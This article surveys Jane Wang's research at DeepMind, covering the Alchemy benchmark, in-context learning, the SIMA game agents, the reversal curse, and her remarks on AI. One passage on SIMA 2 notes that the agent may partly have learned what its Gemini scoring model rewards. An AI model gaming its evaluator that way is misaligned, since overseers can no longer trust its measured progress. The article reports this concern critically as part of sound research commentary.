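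The two games produced different motives. In Cleanup, players only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. The network for Harvest was more complex, perhaps because a player doing very well there may be stripping the trees.

This does not explain how cooperation could arise among independent individuals, because Wang and colleagues judged motives by the group's total reward. They also gave every player perfect knowledge of the others' rewards, which people rarely have. They compare the shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread because the groups that hold it do well.

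### From reviews to a new benchmark

During this period, Wang also helped set out the wider research programme in three reviews. The first was *Reinforcement learning, fast and slow* (Botvinick, Ritter, Wang and others, 2019). *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced deep RL to neuroscientists, who had mostly modelled the brain with networks that learn from correct answers. In *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020), Wang described learning in nature as a set of nested processes. Evolution provides basic abilities, a lifetime of experience teaches general skills such as getting around a city, and both make it easier to find a particular restaurant in a new city. Wang argued that researchers should study how animals and people acquire structured knowledge, instead of concentrating on the knowledge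 they already have.

To study this in machines, researchers need tasks with a structure worth learning. Bandits are easy to analyse but very simple. Collections of video games are richer, but nobody can say exactly what the games have in common or how well a perfect learner would do. In *Alchemy*, Wang, King and colleagues (2021) tried to combine the richness of video games with the ease of analysing bandits.

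Alchemy is a 3D video game in which the player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable, then drops the stones into a cauldron to collect points. A stone is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15. An episode has ten trials, each of which lasts a minute and provides three stones and 12 potions. The potions' effects depend on a hidden "chemistry", which stays the same throughout an episode and changes before the next. There are 167,424 possible chemistries.

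Some rules are the same in every episode. The eight possible stones correspond to the corners of a cube, and potions move a stone along the cube's edges. A potion of a given colour always moves stones in the same direction, and the colours come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, such as red and green. A player who knows this and sees a red potion move a stone along one edge can expect red to do the same on the three parallel edges, and green to reverse all four moves. The main complication is that some edges may be missing.

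For comparison, the team programmed an ideal observer with the permanent rules. It tracks every chemistry that fits its observations and searches for the actions that will earn the most by the end of the trial. It averaged 284 points per episode. A simple program that dipped stones at random until they reached the top value averaged 146.

Two strong RL agents scored 140 and 156 after more than four million episodes of training. To test whether vision and movement were the problem, the team trained the better agent, VMPO, on a symbolic version that replaces the 3D scene with a list of stones and potions. It scored only 155 after a billion episodes.

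VMPO's actions revealed enough to identify the chemistry, but it didn't use the information. Unlike the ideal observer, it used as many potions in the last trial as in the first. When the team told it the chemistry in the symbolic version, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's, so it could plan well enough once it knew the chemistry. Its score also came close without being told when it had to predict extra details during training, such as the number of stones and potions of each type. A suitable network could therefore learn the structure, but reward alone had not been enough to teach it. This is an important limit on the 2016 result, because an outer loop may reward fast learning for a billion episodes without producing it.

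### Where Alchemy stands now

Ritter and Kurth-Nelson soon helped build an agent that came much closer. AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, combined a recurrent network with an episodic memory and trained it on a single graphics processor. But they also changed how the agent chooses a potion. In the standard format, it chooses by position, so the same action may mean pink in one trial and orange in the next. They let it choose a colour directly, which made its memories much easier to reuse. They also penalised wasted moves during training, and without those penalties the score fell to 236. In the standard format, the agent did hardly better than VMPO.

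Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, applied a different method to the same symbolic game. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a million episodes of random play to predict the results of actions. Before each move, their program used these predictions to search through possible futures. Increasing the search from 100 to 10,000 steps per move raised the score from 79 to 252.

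| Player of symbolic Alchemy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random dipping | 146 |
| VMPO, Wang and colleagues | 155 |
| Episodic memory, standard format, AlKhamissi and colleagues | 159 |
| Learned model and search, Pinon and colleagues | 252 |
| Episodic memory, changed format and penalties, AlKhamissi and colleagues | 273 |
| Ideal observer | 284 |

Researchers now also use Alchemy to study how networks learn. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a small transformer to predict the effects of potions, using only chemistries with no missing edges. It learned in stages, first narrowing its answers to the eight stones in the current chemistry and then finding the right one. It was better at combining single steps into a sequence than at working out single steps from longer sequences. In *Can In-Context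 Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) used the symbolic game to test agents rewarded for observations that improve a model's predictions.

The language models Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini beat random dipping in a text version of the game without any training on it. Sawyer, Ke and colleagues reported this in a later revision of *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (2024), which has Wang as last author. They also found that neither model improved significantly from trial to trial without extra help.

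## What has Wang worked on since language models took over, and what has Wang said about AI?

By March 2021, Wang was a senior research scientist at DeepMind and an organiser of the Women in Machine Learning community, according to LDV Capital. She was still at Google DeepMind in April 2026, when she published a paper on how language models store facts. Much of her work in between concerns foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then used for many tasks.

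Wang took an early interest in language models. In September 2020, a few months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, she told Brain Inspired that it was amazing what such models had learned and what people could get them to do with the right prompt. She added that researchers were now asking how to find the models' limits.

### Learning from the prompt

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text. Once trained, it can also learn a new task from examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt lists a few made-up words with their meanings, the model can use them correctly right away without any change to its weights. This resembles the inner loop of meta-RL, in which a network with frozen weights learns which slot machine pays better. In both cases, slow training produces a network that can then learn quickly through changes in its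 activity.

But Wang and colleagues had deliberately trained their meta-RL networks on families of related tasks, and nobody had organized internet text that way. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan, Wang and six others examined whether the training data could explain in-context learning. They showed small transformers a series of labeled handwritten characters, then one more character to label. A network could do this by remembering the label in its weights or by finding it earlier in the series. To test for in-context learning, the team used new characters, whose labels the network could get only from the series.

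In-context learning emerged when the data were "bursty", meaning that a character turned up several times in one series and then not for a long while. It also needed many different characters, most of them rare. It became stronger when the same character could have different labels in different series. Language has all these features. A surname may fill one news story and then disappear for months, and many words change meaning with context.

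Networks that learned well from context tended to remember less in their weights, and vice versa. They managed both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, following a pattern called Zipf's law:

frequency ∝ 1 ÷ rank^α

The best results came with α near 1, roughly its value for words in natural language. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not learn from context, so the type of network mattered too. The experiments used small models and artificial data, so they suggest why large language models learn in context but do not prove it. The paper was an oral presentation at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, according to *Selected research*, Chan's list of publications. In a 2023 follow-up, Chan and other colleagues found that in-context learning can fade if training continues long enough.

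Wang also co-wrote three related papers. *Meta-in-Context Learning in Large Language Models* (2023) showed that a language model can get better at in-context learning after seeing several tasks in a row in its prompt. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), agents that had only imitated an expert's experiments could run useful experiments of their own on new problems. *CogBench* (2024) used seven psychology experiments to compare how 35 language models behave.

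### Finding information worth learning from

In-context learning requires useful information in the input, and an agent in a game has to find that information itself. Sawyer and colleagues tested language models in Alchemy, Wang's game of stones and potions, but started with a much simpler game called Feature World. The model picks up objects one at a time, and a hidden property, such as being blue, determines which ones earn a reward.

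Suppose there are nine objects, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes. If a blue cube earns nothing, neither "blue" nor "cube" is the answer, so the best next choice is an object that is neither blue nor a cube. If that fails too, the object with the remaining colour and the remaining shape must earn the reward. This strategy always succeeds within three picks. Someone who picks at random, and may pick the same object twice, has a one in three chance each time, so the chance of succeeding within three picks is only

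1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70%

Sawyer and colleagues gave each model as many picks as the best strategy could need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two sizes of Gemini 2.5 matched or nearly matched the best strategy, even with more colours. Most models did much worse when the reward depended on a combination, such as blue and cube. With more than seven colours, GPT-4o did no better than picking at random, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to the best strategy.

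The team also tried a 3D version, in which a machine in a factory accepts only objects with the right property. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the video, and it generated instructions for a human player on what to try next. Its choices were nearly as efficient as the best strategy, but it misread the video in 8 of 15 games. It identified the rule significantly more often from its own choices than from random play only when the team excluded games with such errors, so vision seems to have been a bigger problem than reasoning.

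Alchemy was harder, because a model has to remember what it learns across ten trials. To measure learning, the team subtracted the score on the first trial from the average score on the last five. None of the four main models improved significantly without help. Gemini 2.5 already did well in the first trial, which left it less room to improve. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o did not beat the program that dips stones at random.

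The team tried two kinds of help. Telling the models some of the game's permanent rules greatly raised the scores of Claude, GPT-4o and o4-mini, and Claude and Gemini now improved over the ten trials. In a separate condition, each model wrote a summary after every trial and used it in place of the full record. Summaries raised scores less than the rules did, but every model except o4-mini now improved significantly.

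For example, in one episode, Gemini's summary after the first trial listed 1 as the highest value of any stone. By the fifth trial, Gemini had found that large, blue, pointed stones were worth 15, and it put one straight into the cauldron. It then tested another potion on a stone it had no way to improve.

Summaries made little difference to models that already had the rules. This fits the team's explanation that writing summaries helps a model work out the rules. But a summary also replaces a long record with a short one, so some of the benefit may come from having less text to search.

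The team then changed the chemistry after the tenth trial without telling the models. With summaries and some of the rules, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered fully. Before the change, GPT-4o had learned well, but afterwards it and o4-mini did no better than random dipping. Without help, even Gemini and Claude's performance collapsed. So a model may learn a strategy and still fail to replace it when it stops working.

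Each condition had only ten episodes, so a model could have improved slightly without the result reaching significance. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier, and Sawyer and colleagues expected the weakness to shrink as models improved overall.

### Agents that follow instructions

Wang was also one of dozens of people who worked on SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent). Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) introduced the first version. SIMA receives only the screen image and an instruction such as "climb the ladder", and it plays using the keyboard and mouse. The team trained it on recordings of people playing nine commercial games and tested it on about 600 basic skills, each taking around ten seconds. On average, an agent trained on all the games but one did nearly as well on the missing game as an agent trained only on that game.

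The second version followed in November 2025. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), credits Wang as one of the main developers, separately from the project's leaders and partial contributors, but does not specify what each person did.

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, with extra training on games. According to the SIMA Team's technical report, *SIMA 2* (2025), most of the training data came from recordings of human players. Gemini Pro added examples of reasoning and conversation to some of these recordings, and the agent then practised through reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result. It can follow instructions that are much less direct than those its predecessor could follow. For example, when a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it identified the red house as the target.

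In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to experienced human players. It remained weaker at combat and gathering resources. In Minecraft, which it had not trained on, SIMA 2 completed tasks from 26 of the 50 types the team tested, compared with two for the first SIMA. The tasks were also hard for people who had never played Minecraft, who succeeded on about 19% of a sample at their first attempt.

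The extra training was essential. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable effort to find good prompts. But the training also weakened other abilities. SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original Flash-Lite on a coding test, 15.4% lower on mathematics and 19.5% lower on science. The team calls these losses modest, but nearly a fifth of the science score is a lot to lose for an agent that is supposed to keep Gemini's reasoning.

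SIMA 2 can also learn a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The team then trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts. In the Viking survival game ASKA, SIMA 2 at first reached the passing score of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. It eventually passed them all, and its average score rose above that of experienced players.

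The same scoring model both trained the agent and measured its progress, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning what that model scores highly. Better evidence comes from another test, in which the agent followed a person's instructions after practising on tasks set by Gemini. It got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 did, and built a shelter within an hour.

SIMA 2 still struggles with long tasks, and it has a short memory because it has to react quickly. In one experiment, the team had Gemini Pro watch the game, keep a written summary of events, and give SIMA 2 instructions. Summaries had also helped the models in Alchemy.

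Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and said that earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he called playing in real time from the picture alone "hard mode". He was open-minded about its use for robots, but said the real world is both harder and easier than video games.

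### Why "A is B" may not teach "B is A"

Wang once told Simpleweb that she really likes research into why machine learning models work the way they do. Her April 2026 paper is about a failure that Berglund, Tong and colleagues named in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). Suppose a model learns in training that Daphne Barrington, a fictional person, directed the film *A Journey Through Time*. It may be able to complete a sentence that begins with her name, but fail to answer who directed the film.

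Ordinary training explains why this can happen. From a sentence that runs from A to B, a model that predicts the next word learns

p(B | A, relation)

but the reverse question requires

p(A | B, relation)

and nothing in the training sentence makes the model practise that. The failure mainly affects knowledge in the weights. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), models handled such reversals best when the facts were in the prompt. Letting them reason before answering helped somewhat, while ordinary training on the facts failed even when the models had several attempts. Models can also pick the right answer from a multiple-choice list that shows both names, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

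Other researchers had already found training methods that reduce the problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what two of these methods do inside the model. One, masked training, hides words anywhere in a sentence and has the model fill them in using the words on both sides. The other trains an ordinary next-word model on a copy of the sentence with gaps, followed by the complete sentence. During training, the models saw many facts in both directions, so they could learn that the relations were reversible, but they saw the test facts in only one direction.

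| Test | Next-word training | Masked training | Next-word training with a gapped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

In the last two tests, masked training used BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, while the other methods used versions of Gemma 3 with 4 billion, so the table does not show that masked training is the better method. Both methods clearly work better than ordinary training, but both depend on hiding A so that the model has to predict it from B. When the team never hid A, accuracy fell to 0% in all three tests.

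A model that understood the fact might store it once and use it in either direction. To check, the team compared the model's internal activity for 20 facts and their reversals, treating each pattern of activity as a list of numbers, x or y:

distance = 1 − (x · y) ÷ (|x| |y|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. With both methods, a fact and its reversal were far apart.

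A fact and its reversal might still be linked if the model always made the same kind of step between them. To test this, the team trained a simple classifier to distinguish these steps from steps between two different facts. With gapped copies, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts. With masked training, it mostly confused them with steps to other facts about the same subject. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reversal as two separate entries.

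This is plausible but not certain, because the classifier could detect only linear patterns and the model might use a more complicated link. The two analyses also differ on a detail. The distances suggest that gapped copies lead the model to group facts by subject more strongly, whereas the classifier suggests masked training does. Still, a model can evidently pass a test of reversal without a single, flexible piece of knowledge behind its answer.

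### Wang's views on AI

Wang's most detailed public comments on AI come from interviews between 2019 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. In *Things you only know if you're an AI research scientist* (FitzGerald, 2019), a short piece for Time Out, she said AI was still a long way from thinking like people. Her example was seeing a phone or a television and knowing what you can do with it. She also valued working in London, where researchers can see how AI affects a diverse population, because work that will affect everybody "can't be done with just one group of people in mind".

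In March 2021, Wang told LDV Capital that AI could not solve problems creatively or find insights into problems unlike any it had seen. To her, music from the models of the time sounded like remixes of their training data. But she said she had no idea how close more creative AI was, and suspected that one missing insight could bring a jump in ability. Her assessment of AI's limits is now out of date, because in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that people had sought for decades.

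On Brain Inspired in 2020, Wang described neuroscience and AI as "two sides of the same coin", with neuroscientists taking apart a mind that already works and AI researchers trying to build one. She had met AI researchers who were disappointed that neuroscience could not tell them how to program some mental ability. She thought they expected the wrong thing, because neuroscientists are not trying to engineer anything. She still expected the brain to be useful because it is the only example of the general intelligence that AI researchers want to create.

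She also said the most exciting kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would probably be "interwoven throughout our society". She did not expect AGI to be a separate entity that people could keep at a distance, so she thought researchers needed to learn which rewards and ways of learning make both people and machines cooperate. This was one of her reasons for studying how agents could evolve a motive to cooperate. She saw a similar problem in social networks, which she said companies mostly build to increase engagement or advertising revenue rather than to help people communicate well.

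At the end of the interview, Wang recommended *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about how to make advanced AI safe and keep it in line with human values. She said she "quite liked" it, which does not mean that she agrees with Russell's proposals. The host had planned to ask her about AI ethics, but they ran out of time. Wang did not explain her own position on alignment in detail in any of these interviews.
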